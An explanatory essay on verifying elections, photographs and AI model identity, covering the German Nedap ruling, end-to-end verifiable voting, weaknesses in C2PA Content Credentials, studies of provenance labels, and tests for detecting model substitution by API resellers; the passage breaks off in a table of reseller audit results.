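In March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) held that citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The Nedap voting machines did not allow this, so their use was unconstitutional.

The judges reasoned that voters hand over the power of the state in an election, so they must be able to convince themselves that the handover was lawful. Officials' duty to run the election properly is not enough. In a republic, all citizens share responsibility for elections, including monitoring them.

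The judges also had a practical reason. Falsifying paper ballots on a large scale takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery, whereas one altered program can affect every machine that runs it. Officials could check that the number of votes on a Nedap machine matched the number of voters, but not whether the machine had credited the votes to the right parties, and a recount would only have read the same memory again.

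The court held that expert tests, seals, guarded storage and criminal penalties could not make up for this. Publishing the source code would not have helped much either, because only specialists can judge it, and they would do so long before anyone votes. But the court would accept a machine that also prints each vote on paper for the voter to check, or a scanner that counts paper ballots, because people without technical knowledge can recount the paper.

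The 2005 result stood, since nothing suggested that the machines had miscounted. The court objected that voters had no good reason to trust the count, even if it was right. This is close to O'Neill's distinction between trust and trustworthiness.

The judges explicitly left open whether some other technology could meet the standard without paper. Gat (2026), in *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, thinks the ruling in effect excludes systems that rely on complex cryptography, because voters need a program to check the proof. *OpenVoting* (2019), which proposes such a system, says only that careful evaluation is needed to determine whether it is simple enough for the court.

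### Three checks on an encrypted vote

An election is easiest to verify when officials publish every voter's name and vote. Each voter can find her own line and anybody can add up the total, but no vote is secret. *End-to-end verifiability* (Benaloh, Rivest and colleagues, 2014) starts from this example and then replaces the names with pseudonyms. That leaves voters open to pressure, since an employer can demand to know a pseudonym. The authority can also cheat by giving the same pseudonym to two people who vote the same way. Both will find "their" line, and the authority can use the spare line for a false vote.

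Their next step is to publish the names beside encrypted votes. The encryption mixes in a random number, so two votes for the same candidate look different. Such an election is end-to-end verifiable if people can check three things:

- cast as intended: the encrypted vote contains the candidate the voter chose
- recorded as cast: the same encrypted vote appears on the public list
- counted as recorded: the announced result matches the votes on the list

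For the second check, the voter or somebody she asks compares the code on her receipt with the list. Officials can make the third check possible in two ways without revealing who cast which vote. They can shuffle the encrypted votes before opening them and publish a proof that they changed none, or they can add up the votes while they are still encrypted. As a simplified example of adding, suppose three people vote 1, 0 and 1 on a yes-or-no question, and hide their votes by adding the secret numbers 52, 17 and 80. The public list shows 53, 17 and 81, which add up to 151. If the officials reveal only that the secret numbers total 149, everybody can work out that there were two yes votes, but not who cast them. Real systems use public-key encryption, and also need a proof that each vote is 0 or 1, so that nobody can enter a vote of 100.

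Anyone with suitable software can check the count. But only the voter can check that her own vote is right, because nobody else knows what she chose, as *Towards end-to-end verifiable online voting* (2019) points out. A list padded with invented voters could pass all three checks. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021) therefore treats eligibility separately, with observers confirming that the number of votes equals the number of voters and, if possible, that every voter was entitled to vote.

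### Making the machine open a ballot

The first check is the hardest. A voter who chooses Alice on a screen gets a code, but can't tell whether it hides a vote for Alice or for Bob. If the machine revealed the random number it used to make the code, the voter could check the code, but could also prove to a vote buyer how they had voted.

The cryptographer Josh Benaloh's solution is to let a voter test ballots that she will not cast. The machine encrypts her choice and commits to the resulting code before asking whether she wants to cast the ballot or challenge it. If she challenges it, the machine must reveal the random number it used in the encryption. Any computer can then encrypt her choice with that number and check whether the same code comes out. The opened ballot is no longer secret, so the machine discards it and she votes again. She may challenge as many ballots as she likes, and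 the one she casts is never opened.

A voter never gets direct proof about the ballot she casts. Her evidence is that a machine rigged to cheat would have had to do so before she revealed which ballots she would open. Voters in the 2014 state election in Victoria, Australia, had a paper version of this choice between casting a ballot and opening it. According to *Secure and Verifiable Electronic Voting in Practice* (2015), they could either vote with the candidate list they received or have it audited.

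In Switzerland, each voter receives a sheet in advance with a four-digit code for every candidate, and after voting online she should see her candidate's code on the screen. A virus on her computer has no access to the sheet, so it would have to guess the code. The computer scientist Véronique Cortier described this method to a French parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 10*, 2025) and said that it needed several servers and a lot of other infrastructure.

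### How many voters have to check

Suppose each ballot has a probability p of being checked, independently of the others, and a cheat alters k of them. The chance that every altered ballot escapes is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so

$$P(\text{at least one caught}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If voters check 1% of ballots and a cheat alters 300, the chance of catching at least one altered ballot is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, whether 30,000 or 30 million ballots were cast. The 99% of voters who don't check their ballots also benefit from these checks.

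Close elections are harder to protect. If a candidate leads by 19 votes, moving 10 of her ballots to her rival reverses the result, and checking 1% of ballots would catch this less than 10% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching it, voters would have to check about 26% of ballots.

The formula also assumes that a cheating machine cannot predict which voters will challenge their ballots. Suppose half the voters never challenge a ballot and the other half challenge 2% of theirs. The average challenge rate is still 1%, but a machine that can tell the two groups apart can alter the first group's votes without risk.

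Officials must also believe voters' complaints. A voter who says that she chose Alice and the machine opened a vote for Bob may be right, but she may also have pressed the wrong key or be lying to discredit the election. If officials take only one complaint in ten seriously, checking 1% of ballots is only as effective as checking 0.1%, and the chance of exposing 300 altered ballots falls from 95% to 26%.

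Benaloh and colleagues discuss ways to settle such disputes. A digital signature on each receipt makes forgery hard, but a machine rigged to drop votes could print invalid signatures on the receipts for those votes. Voters would therefore have to check the signature before leaving the polling station, perhaps with a phone, and somebody would have to see that the machine printed the receipt and the voter didn't bring it in. Another option is to send in test voters at random. Their votes are not secret, so observers can film everything they do.

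### Whether voters check

Estonia has the longest record of online voting in public elections. In the local elections of October 2025, voters cast 270,818 of 594,117 votes online, or 46%, according to the official elections site (Valimised.ee, 2025). After voting on a computer, an Estonian can check her vote with a phone app. The app fetches the encrypted vote from the server and uses the random number from its encryption to show which candidate it contains.

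*Verifiable Internet Voting in Estonia* (Heiberg and Willemson) reports that voters verified 3.43% of online votes in 2013 and 4.04% in 2014. Nearly 10% of online voters verified their votes in the 2024 European election, the highest share up to then, according to *I-voting* (2025) by RIA, the state authority responsible for the system. If people checked at random, an attacker who altered 86 votes would have had a 95% chance of being detected at the 2013 rate. At a rate of 10%, an attacker would face the same chance after altering 29 votes.

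Voters who check are probably not a random sample, though, and an attacker might guess that somebody who has never installed the app will not start now. *E-voting in Estonia* (2016) also explains that a dishonest server could show the app one encrypted vote and store another. Because the app reveals the vote, it works for only 30 minutes, which makes it harder for someone to force a voter to prove her choice.

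France has had much less checking. In the 2023 parliamentary by-elections for citizens abroad, Cortier, Gaudry and Glondu ran a website where online voters could check their receipts. In *Rapport de vérifiabilité individuelle* (2023), they report 45 distinct receipts from three constituencies over two rounds, all of which matched a ballot. Only two came from one constituency's first round. If somebody had removed 5% of the ballots there, two random checks would have had about a 10% chance of revealing it. Even with 13 receipts, the number from the best-checked round, the chance would have been only 49%.

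A misconfigured key also left 18 voters unable to confirm that their first-round ballots had counted. The researchers did not hear about this for ten days, then fixed it within an hour. The fault was harmless, but a real attack might also have gone unreported for days.

Laboratory studies suggest that many people do not understand what the checks are for. *Intelligo Ut Confido* describes a study in which voters drew how they thought three verifiable systems worked. They concentrated on the act of voting, and the verification features remained unclear to them. In another study, people seemed to understand verification better after seeing a possible threat, such as somebody manipulating a vote, but voters in a real election would rarely have that help.

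Better design may avoid some of these problems. In *Belenios with cast-as-intended*, Cortier, Gaudry and colleagues (2024) redesigned the interface of a system whose checks depend on voters making random choices. Participants found it usable, and their choices seemed random enough for the checks to work. This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own system.

Trust in online voting may have little to do with these checks. Kozminski University's *What drives internet voting* summarises research in which people's views of the institutions around them mattered more than their age or education. If so, a well-liked government could keep voters' trust while running an unverifiable system, and verification might do little to help an unpopular one.

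### An election that nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's cryptographers, elects its board with Helios, an online system that offers Benaloh's challenge. Members voted for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November 2025. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and decryption required all three parts, so that no two trustees could read individual votes without the third. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part, as Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Nobody could compute the result, so the IACR held the election again from 21 November to 20 December (IACR, 2025).

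These voters and trustees understood the mathematics as well as anyone, and there was no sign of cheating, but the system had no spare key and no paper ballots to count. According to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025), Yung resigned as trustee, and any two of the three parts will be enough in future. If each trustee has a 2% chance of losing a key, needing all three parts gives a 5.9% chance of an uncountable election, while needing two gives about 0.12%. The drawback is that two trustees acting together could read members' votes.

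### Checking through somebody else

Most voters will never run a proof checker, and Benaloh and colleagues do not expect them to. Parties, newspapers and campaign groups can write their own checking programs, and each voter can decide whose to trust. Rival parties have opposite interests, so an error that helps one gives the others a reason to report it. Nor does a checker who finds an error have to be taken at her word, because she can point to a specific fault that other people can confirm by hand. One honest and competent checker can therefore expose a false count even if ten others miss it. (Ten parties that all run the same program are still one opinion, by Goldman's reasoning.)

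Most voters in paper elections also rely on others to stay and watch the ballot box. But any voter could stay, and would understand what she saw. Cortier told the French inquiry that voters can work out for themselves why paper voting is secure. For instance, the ban on writing on a ballot stops anybody from forcing a voter to add a mark that would identify it. She and her colleague Pierrick Gaudry design voting software and have done research under contract for companies that sell it. They nevertheless testified that no electronic system is as safe as in-person paper voting in France, and saw no reason to replace it.

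France has tried delegated checking for its citizens abroad. In 2022 the foreign ministry appointed Cortier, Gaudry and Stéphane Glondu to check the online parliamentary vote. *Rapport de vérifiabilité* (2022) describes how they recomputed each candidate's votes in 11 constituencies from the encrypted ballots. They found nothing wrong, but Cortier told the inquiry that they had seen only a small part of the process and had assumed that voters' computers were honest. Debant and Hirschi then studied the code that voters' browsers received. *Reversing, Breaking, and Fixing the French Legislative Election E-Voting Protocol* reports two vulnerabilities that would let an attacker who controlled the server, or the connection to it, defeat the integrity of the election. The ministry had also chosen the checkers, and by Benaloh and colleagues' definition, a system that only a privileged few can verify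 is not end-to-end verifiable.

Having specialists check the proofs probably falls short of the German standard, even when voters can choose the specialists. The proofs avoid one of the court's objections to official testing, because they concern the actual ballots and not a sample machine. But the judges also gave little weight to published source code that only specialists can evaluate, and voters can't evaluate a proof checker either. A system that uses cryptography alongside a paper ballot should meet the standard, but only because of the paper.

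Voters abroad may be a different case. The court accepted postal voting, even though it is less open to public monitoring, because it allows more people to take part. Cortier made a similar argument for France, where online voting replaced a postal system in which voters could not be sure that their ballots had arrived.

Gat's proposal would let voters check the election themselves instead of delegating the task. A transparent lottery machine in the booth draws a number, and the voter picks a candidate on a screen. The voting machine marks a paper ballot for the sealed box and prints a receipt with a number beside every candidate. Her number is beside the candidate she chose, and the others come from earlier voters, so a stranger who sees the receipt cannot tell which is hers. Officials later publish every pair of number and candidate in lists of around 5,000, short enough for people to search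 and count by hand. The secrecy is weaker than with encryption, since anyone with both the receipt and the authority's private records could work out her vote. Gat accepts the weaker secrecy so that voters can check without software.

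## Content Credentials on photographs and video

Someone who sees a news photograph online usually has nothing to compare it with, unlike a voter, who can compare her receipt with what she remembers choosing. Content Credentials are signed records of where a picture, video or sound recording came from and how it was edited. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and other companies develop the format through the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. In a white paper, C2PA (2025) defines provenance as the facts about the history of a piece of digital content.

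### From the camera to the checking tool

Suppose Nadia photographs a flooded street with a camera that supports the format. The camera hashes the image and lists claims about it, such as that it is a photograph taken at a certain time and place. It signs the hash and the claims with a secret key, then stores them in the image file with a certificate for the key. This signed package is called a manifest.

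A camera's clock can be set wrong, so a manifest usually also includes a signed date from an outside timestamping service. This proves that the signed data existed by that date, though the data could be older.

If Nadia brightens the picture in an editing program that supports the format, the program adds a second manifest that describes the edit and links to the first. An AI image generator can also sign a manifest that contains the claim that AI made the picture.

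A reader, or a website acting for them, can then run a checking tool on the file. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study for Microsoft (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes the steps. The tool looks for a manifest, checks that the signature comes from someone with a valid certificate on a list of trusted signers, and compares the hash in the manifest with a new hash of the file.

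Many pictures lose their manifests through ordinary use. A screenshot is a new file without the old record, and social media sites often strip the record from uploads. The American NSA (2025) and agencies in Australia and elsewhere therefore described two additions. One is an invisible watermark, a slight change to the pixels that software can read even after some editing. It can carry a number that leads to a stored copy of the manifest. The other is a media fingerprint, a hash designed to stay the same after small changes, so software can use it to look the picture up in a database.

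### A true record of a misleading picture

A valid manifest shows that the holder of an accepted key made claims about a file, and that nobody has since changed the parts the signature covers. Young and colleagues point out that whether to believe the claims depends on how far the reader trusts the signer.

Even a camera that works perfectly can only record the light that reaches it. If Nadia photographs a screen that shows an AI-made flood, her camera will correctly sign the picture as a photograph. A caption can also mislead. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, 2023) gives the example of a genuine photograph in which a meteor seems to fall into a volcano, although calculations put the meteor about 10 km to the north. A manifest could have confirmed that nobody had edited the picture, and a reader might easily have taken that as support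 for the caption, much as people misread the padlock.

Supporters make a better case for uses where software does the checking. Ibrahim (2026) argues in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions* that AI systems helping to decide insurance claims or military strikes should work from authenticated pictures. Ibrahim is an executive at Truepic, which sells authentication technology, and concedes that the technology is "not a silver bullet". But an insurer can require customers to use a particular camera app and have software reject any picture without a manifest, so nobody has to notice that a manifest is missing.

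For news organisations, the purpose of Content Credentials is shifting from exposing fakes to proving that real footage is real, according to the Japanese columnist 小寺 (2026). The column, *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報 「本物の映像」をどう証明するか、AIと戦争が変えた「C2PA」の意義*, discusses disinformation aimed at Ukraine's public broadcaster.

### The 2026 security analysis

Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested whether the system could support such proof. Most work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the NSA. They concluded in April that nobody should yet rely on Content Credentials for journalism, legal evidence or financial disclosures.

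They found that the specification promises only that a checking tool can detect tampering with the manifest and changes to certain parts of the file. They added three goals they consider essential: the tool should report the same time as the camera, different tools should give the same results, and a tool should detect a change to any part of the file. In their judgement, the system achieves none of these five goals. The standard is strict, because a single way around a check is enough to fail it, so failing doesn't mean that every altered picture gets through.

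The timestamp protects the camera's signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so somebody can remove it and attach another. Golaszewski and colleagues did this to one image, and a public checking tool displayed the new date with no warning that it might not be the original. If the timestamping service is honest, a replacement will carry a later date, which could make an old picture of a riot look recent.

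**Location.** The specification lets a signer leave parts of a file unsigned, partly so that a photographer can later remove private details. Google's Pixel 10 Pro leaves the GPS location unsigned. The researchers changed the location in a photograph, and a certified checking tool displayed the false location.

**Revoked certificates.** In September 2025, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* reported that a Nikon camera could sign a picture that included an image from a camera without Content Credentials. Adam Horshack, who found the flaw, used it to get a signature on an AI image. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon had paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate that November.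 Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature on the AI image as valid, while Verifieddit, another certified tool, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate, so a reader who tried both could not have told which was right.

**Expiry.** Arizona's Secretary of State published signed images in a pilot programme. One image passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, though the file had not changed. American law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. C2PA writes in its security notes that tools can validate a manifest "indefinitely", even after the signer's certificate expires. This requires a trusted timestamp showing that the file was signed before the certificate expired, and the timestamp is optional.

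C2PA certifies cameras and checking tools based largely on what their makers report. Its programme did not examine how the products worked or look at their source code.

None of these failures required breaking a hash or a signature. Golaszewski and colleagues call the underlying cryptography battle-tested and blame how the system uses it.

| Failure | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|
| Replaceable timestamp | The specification, because the signed data does not refer to the timestamp |
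| Alterable location | The specification, which permits unsigned areas, and Google's decision to put the location in one |
| Accepted revoked certificate | The specification, which makes the check optional, and the tools that omit it |
| Contradictory results | Loose rules in the specification, and certification that does not catch the differences |
| Camera that signed an AI image | Nikon's software |
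| Certified products that break the rules | The certification programme |

C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in version 2.3 of its specification, from January 2026, and Google adopted some in the Pixel 10 Pro. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.4, from April, addresses none of their remaining concerns. In its security notes, C2PA defends its existing approach to revocation, in which a signer can obtain proof when it signs that its certificate has not been revoked, so that a checking tool does not have to look this up later. This would not have helped with Nikon, whose certificate had not yet been revoked when the camera signed the AI image.

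Young and colleagues report that the certification programme now also assigns security levels to signing certificates. But *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-made image that a checking tool accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which holds the highest level. YouTube also labelled a forged video "captured with a camera", until Google removed the label, apparently by hand. The phone's security chip had signed files that did not come from the camera, even though the secret key never left the chip.

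In October, Buchanan's *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (2026) described a second demonstration, a photograph that appeared to show the winning lottery numbers hours before the draw. The signature and timestamp were genuine, but they covered none of the picture, so Buchanan could change the numbers afterwards. No checking tool that Buchanan could find reported anything unusual. A tool could easily reject a signature that covers nothing, but some file formats need to leave a few bytes unsigned. Buchanan suggests that the specification should list exactly those bytes for each format.

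### Making real pictures look fake

Forgery is only one danger. Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

In the first kind, an attacker takes a genuine photograph, perhaps of police hitting a protester, and uses an AI tool to change a small patch of sky. The tool adds its watermark and signs a manifest that correctly records that AI modified part of the picture, so the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature or steal a key. If a website checks only the watermark and displays "AI-generated", people may dismiss the whole photograph as a fake.

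For the second kind, the attacker removes the manifest and watermark from an AI image and signs it again as a photograph, using a stolen certificate. A checking tool will accept it if nobody has reported the theft or the tool's list of trusted signers is out of date.

Young and colleagues suggest that websites counter the first attack by showing which part of the picture somebody edited, with a small copy of the original if possible. The reader could then see that only the sky had changed. Their main advice is to show the public only high-confidence results, which a tool can get in two ways:

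- the file contains a valid manifest, and the hashes match
- a watermark leads to a stored manifest, and the hash in it matches the file

Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, and only 20 met this standard. The others include a watermark on a file that somebody has since edited, and a fingerprint that merely resembles one in a database. Investigators could still use such clues, but the researchers think most people would read too much into them.

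"High confidence" here refers to the record, not what the picture shows. Young and colleagues also say that an ordinary offline camera cannot provide it, because somebody could tamper with the signing, and they recommend secure hardware. The Pixel that signed Buchanan's forgeries had such hardware, so secure hardware probably makes forgery harder without preventing it.

Showing only high-confidence results also means showing nothing for most pictures, since most have no manifest. Young and colleagues expect that people may grow suspicious of such pictures as manifests become common. People would then be less likely to believe a witness who films an atrocity on an old phone. Officials would also find it easier to dismiss real evidence as AI-generated, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

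### How people read a provenance record

Feng's experiment supports the advice to be careful about what the public sees. The 595 participants, from the US and UK, looked at nine posts in an imitation of Twitter. They rated how much they trusted each picture or video and how far they agreed with a claim about it, both from 1 to 5. They then rated the posts again with provenance records they could open. The records were mock-ups that followed C2PA's design guidelines.

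About half the participants saw only normal records. The others saw some marked "incomplete", which means that somebody used an editing program that did not update the record, and some marked "invalid", which means that somebody had tampered with it. The researchers did not explain these words, because social media sites seldom explain theirs. For the group that saw all three, the average ratings changed as follows:

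| Record | Claim about the picture | Change in trust | Change in agreement with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | True | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Incomplete | True | −0.53 | −0.45 |
| Invalid | True | −1.14 | −1.24 |
| Normal | False | −0.15 | −0.25 |
| Incomplete | False | −0.66 | −0.86 |
| Invalid | False | −0.68 | −0.57 |

The records helped people recognise deceptive montages, lowering trust in one by 0.75 points and in another by 0.65. But honest posts with a faulty record also lost trust, and an "invalid" record made people's judgments of those posts less accurate.

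Everyone rated the plain posts first, so some of these changes may come from seeing a post twice. Comparing people who saw normal records with people who saw faulty ones avoids this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups. Trust in one genuine news picture fell 0.48 points more with an "incomplete" record than with a normal one, and trust in another fell 1.13 points more with an "invalid" record. Each result comes from a single picture, but the second is a large difference on a five-point scale.

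Feng thinks participants confused the credibility of the record with that of the picture. One praised the change of colour because it indicated "a problem with the image", when it indicated a problem with the record. Another could not tell whether "invalid" meant that the picture had failed a check or that the check had gone wrong. Yet participants rated their own understanding of the display at an average of 4.11 out of 5.

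It is reasonable to trust a picture somewhat less after tampering, but an incomplete record may only mean that a newspaper cropped the picture in an old program. The Arizona image shows that a record can stop validating even when nobody has changed the file. Feng also warns that an attacker could damage records on purpose to discredit genuine pictures. This would have much the same effect as a reversal attack and take less skill.

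### How people read an AI label

Many social media sites show a short label such as "AI-generated" instead of the signed record. The site may have based the label on that record, a detection program, or the uploader's word. A viewer usually cannot check the label, and it does not give the picture's history.

In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) tested labels of this kind on 1,354 people from the US and the EU. Each person saw 24 posts and said whether they believed the claim in each. Half the posts had AI-made images, the other half had human-made ones, and half of each kind made a true claim. One group saw no labels. A second group saw every AI image labelled "AI-Generated". In another group, a third of the posts had the wrong label or were missing one.

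Compared with people who saw no labels, the two groups that saw them changed their beliefs in this way:

| Image | Claim | Belief when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made | False | Lower, as intended |
| AI-made | True | Lower, a mistake |
| Human-made | False | Higher, a mistake |
| Human-made | True | No significant change |

The intended benefit was small. People correctly rejected a false claim with an AI image 84.9% of the time when the image was labeled and 82.1% of the time when it was not. An earlier study by Wittenberg and colleagues also found that labels reduced belief in AI images, but all of its images were misleading, so it could not have detected the two mistakes.

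To measure whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones, Höltervennhoff and colleagues used a statistic called sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the share of true claims that a person believes, and F is the share of false claims they believe. The function z turns each share into a position on a bell curve. Someone who believes true and false claims equally often scores 0, and a higher score means better calibrated trust. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At the participants' average level of caution, a person would believe roughly 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones without labels, and 40% and 25% with them. The labels therefore made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

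The effect in a real feed would depend on how often AI images accompany false claims. In the experiment, they were as likely to illustrate true claims as false ones, so whether a picture had a label didn't help readers judge the claim. Distrusting labelled posts would work better if most realistic AI images in a feed accompany false claims, and worse if newspapers routinely use AI for harmless illustrations.

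The increased belief in false claims with human-made images resembles the implied truth effect, which Pennycook and colleagues found with fact-checking labels. When a site labels some items as false, people believe the rest more, as if those had passed a check. The inference is even weaker with AI labels, because they don't indicate whether a claim is true. A real photograph of an old riot can still accompany a false claim about last night. Feng found a similar but slight effect, in which people trusted normal records 0.08 points more when other posts had faulty ones.

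Before the survey, Höltervennhoff and colleagues had discussed labels with 18 people in small groups. Most liked the idea, and many said wrong labels would make them lose confidence in the system. But people in the survey kept relying on labels even when a third of the posts were mislabeled. They may not have noticed the errors.

### Signed records and labels in use

LinkedIn shows viewers the available information from a signed record. According to *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026), TikTok and Meta can also detect Content Credentials but turn them into plain AI labels. Meta's label shows whether it came from a technical signal or from the uploader. YouTube labels videos made with its own AI tools, requires uploaders to disclose other realistic AI content, and displays "captured with a camera" on some signed videos.

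People often miss these labels, some of which appear only in a video's description or a menu. *Signals of Provenance* (Ide, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 sighted people and 13 who were blind or had low vision. Both groups often overlooked the platforms' labels and relied more on titles and comments, which anybody can write.

Many AI images have no label to miss. LeeYouk cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, who uploaded AI content with standard provenance signals. The sites labelled only 61% of it. Of the deepfakes that experts identified in the audit's high-risk categories, 33% carried a label from the site. If genuine pictures never get one by mistake, the calculation for an unlabelled picture is

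$$\frac{P(\text{no label} \mid \text{deepfake})}{P(\text{no label} \mid \text{genuine})} = \frac{0.67}{1} = 0.67$$

A viewer who thinks a picture has a 10% chance of being a deepfake should lower that estimate only to about 7% when she sees no label.

On 6 October 2026 the British government began a trial of signed records on some of its own digital content. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* says the public can use Adobe's Inspect tool to confirm that something came from the government and that nobody has changed it "in a misleading way". A tool can detect many changes, but a person has to judge whether a change is misleading. Inspect had also accepted the revoked Nikon certificate and rejected the unchanged Arizona image. Because only some government content has a record, a citizen cannot conclude that a video without one is fake. A bank customer who sees no company name in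 her browser has the same difficulty.

European law concentrates on labelling AI content. The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them, and requires people to disclose deepfakes. It exempts some routine edits and sets lighter rules for obvious art and satire. Young and colleagues write that the marking duty applies from August 2026 as far as is technically feasible, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These rules should produce more labels, but a forger can use a tool that adds no mark, or remove the mark afterwards, and the result may seem more credible because it has no label.

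California goes further in requiring provenance for real pictures. As the law stood in January 2026, large platforms will have to display provenance information from 2027, and new cameras will have to offer it from 2028. Young and colleagues worry that the wording may lead platforms to also display unsigned information, which anybody can edit.

### Names that travel with the file

WITNESS, a human rights group, generally supports transparency rules for AI but warns that Content Credentials can expose the identities of people who make photographs and video. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) includes a scenario from a WITNESS report. A documentary filmmaker enters her name when she installs her editing software, which by default adds it to every file she exports. Later she films a confrontation between managers and workers and sends the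 clip anonymously to a press freedom group. The clip contains her name because she never opened the settings panel where she could have turned this off.

McCollum (2026), in *Privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems*, compared the WITNESS findings with the security analysis by Golaszewski and colleagues. Removing the name may not be enough, because details such as software versions and the order of edits can link photographs to one device even if the camera uses a new certificate for each one. People who check pictures also reveal information about themselves. A website that checks uploads receives the whole file, the user's internet address and the time, and some tools that run on the user's own computer contact a server every minute while she works.

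Privacy was also a reason for two of the weaknesses the security researchers found, the unsigned location and the optional check for revoked certificates. The researchers argue that protecting privacy requires neither. A photographer could remove her location under an additional signature, and a tool could download a list of all revoked certificates instead of asking about a single certificate. The specification currently forbids such lists.

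WITNESS objects to compulsory identification. Better engineering would not resolve this objection, because a government could, without any change to the specification, require journalists to register with a national authority before their pictures may carry valid credentials.

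## Proving which AI model is answering

An AI image generator can sign a record of what it made, but someone who pays a company to run a language model usually gets no such record. She sends text and receives an answer labeled with a model's name. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights, on computers she cannot inspect.

In model substitution, a provider serves a different model from the one it told the customer it would use. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats this as cost-cutting that breaks an implicit contract, even when the provider means no harm. A provider that charges for a large model but runs a small one keeps the money it saves on computing power. A milder way to save money is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. The model then needs less memory but answers slightly differently. A provider can also run the right model but let it reason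 for less time than the customer paid for, a problem that *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) addresses.

Resellers have both a motive and an opportunity to swap one model for another. OpenAI and Anthropic don't sell access in some countries, and their prices are high for students. This has created a market for services that sell access to well-known models without disclosing how they get it. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these services "shadow APIs". (An API is a connection through which one program uses another.) They found 17 of them in the code behind 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. If such a service swaps the model, the papers that used it report results for a model their authors never tested.

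Asking a model its name does not prove which model is answering, because the reply is generated like any other text. Operators normally put hidden instructions in front of each conversation, and one line there is enough to make a cheap model give the name of an expensive one. A model on an honest service can also give the wrong name, because its training text may include conversations with other companies' models. Many services send the model's name in a separate field with each reply, but this is no more reliable, since whoever runs the server fills it in.

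### Signed model files

A developer can sign a model's weights the way it signs a program. This works for people who download the model and run it themselves, but a customer of an online service never receives the weights, so the provider could show her a valid signature for a large model while running a smaller one.

Many companies keep the weights of their best models secret, but they could still publish a hash of the weights without revealing them. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assume that providers will do this in the auditing system they propose in *Trusting What You Cannot See*. The hash gives everyone a fixed reference, but separate evidence is needed to show that the server used those weights. The reference is also strict, because a quantised copy has a different hash even if its answers are almost indistinguishable from the original's.

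### Comparing the answers

A customer can test the answers instead. The same model rarely gives the same text twice, because the software picks each word partly at random, so a test has to compare many answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia and collected about ten answers to each from a trusted copy of the model and ten from the source under test. They then counted how often two answers to the same snippet had the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position. With P for the trusted copy, Q for the other source and k for the average number of matches, the difference between them is

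$$D = k_{PP} + k_{QQ} - 2k_{PQ}$$

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match in 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If an answer from the copy and an answer from the service also match in 12 on average, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match in only 7, D is 12 + 12 − (2 × 7) = 10. To find out whether a D of 10 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles all the answers into two random piles, computes D again, and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a D of at least 10, the tester concludes that the two sources differ.

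In trials on models that the researchers had quantised or watermarked themselves, the test typically detected the change 77.4% of the time. It was much weaker against the mildest quantisation, from 32 bits per weight to 16. It always detected a swap between two unrelated models, but detected a swap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time. This weakness matters because a provider could save a lot of money by substituting the smaller version for the larger one.

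In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some were further off than a completely different model would have been. Quantisation, a watermark or a badly configured server can also cause such differences, so they don't prove that a service substituted another model.

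Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers had a trusted copy to compare with. When a model's weights are secret, the only reference is the developer's own service, and many customers use resellers because they cannot reach that service. The developer may also change the service without notice.

### An audit of resellers

Zhang and colleagues did have access to the official services. In late 2025 they tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, 24 cases in all. They used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap, which sent each one chosen questions and found the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 cases (46%), the closest match was not the model the reseller claimed to provide. In three more, the closest match was the claimed model, but the match was unusually poor.

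| Model named to the customer | Closest match | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
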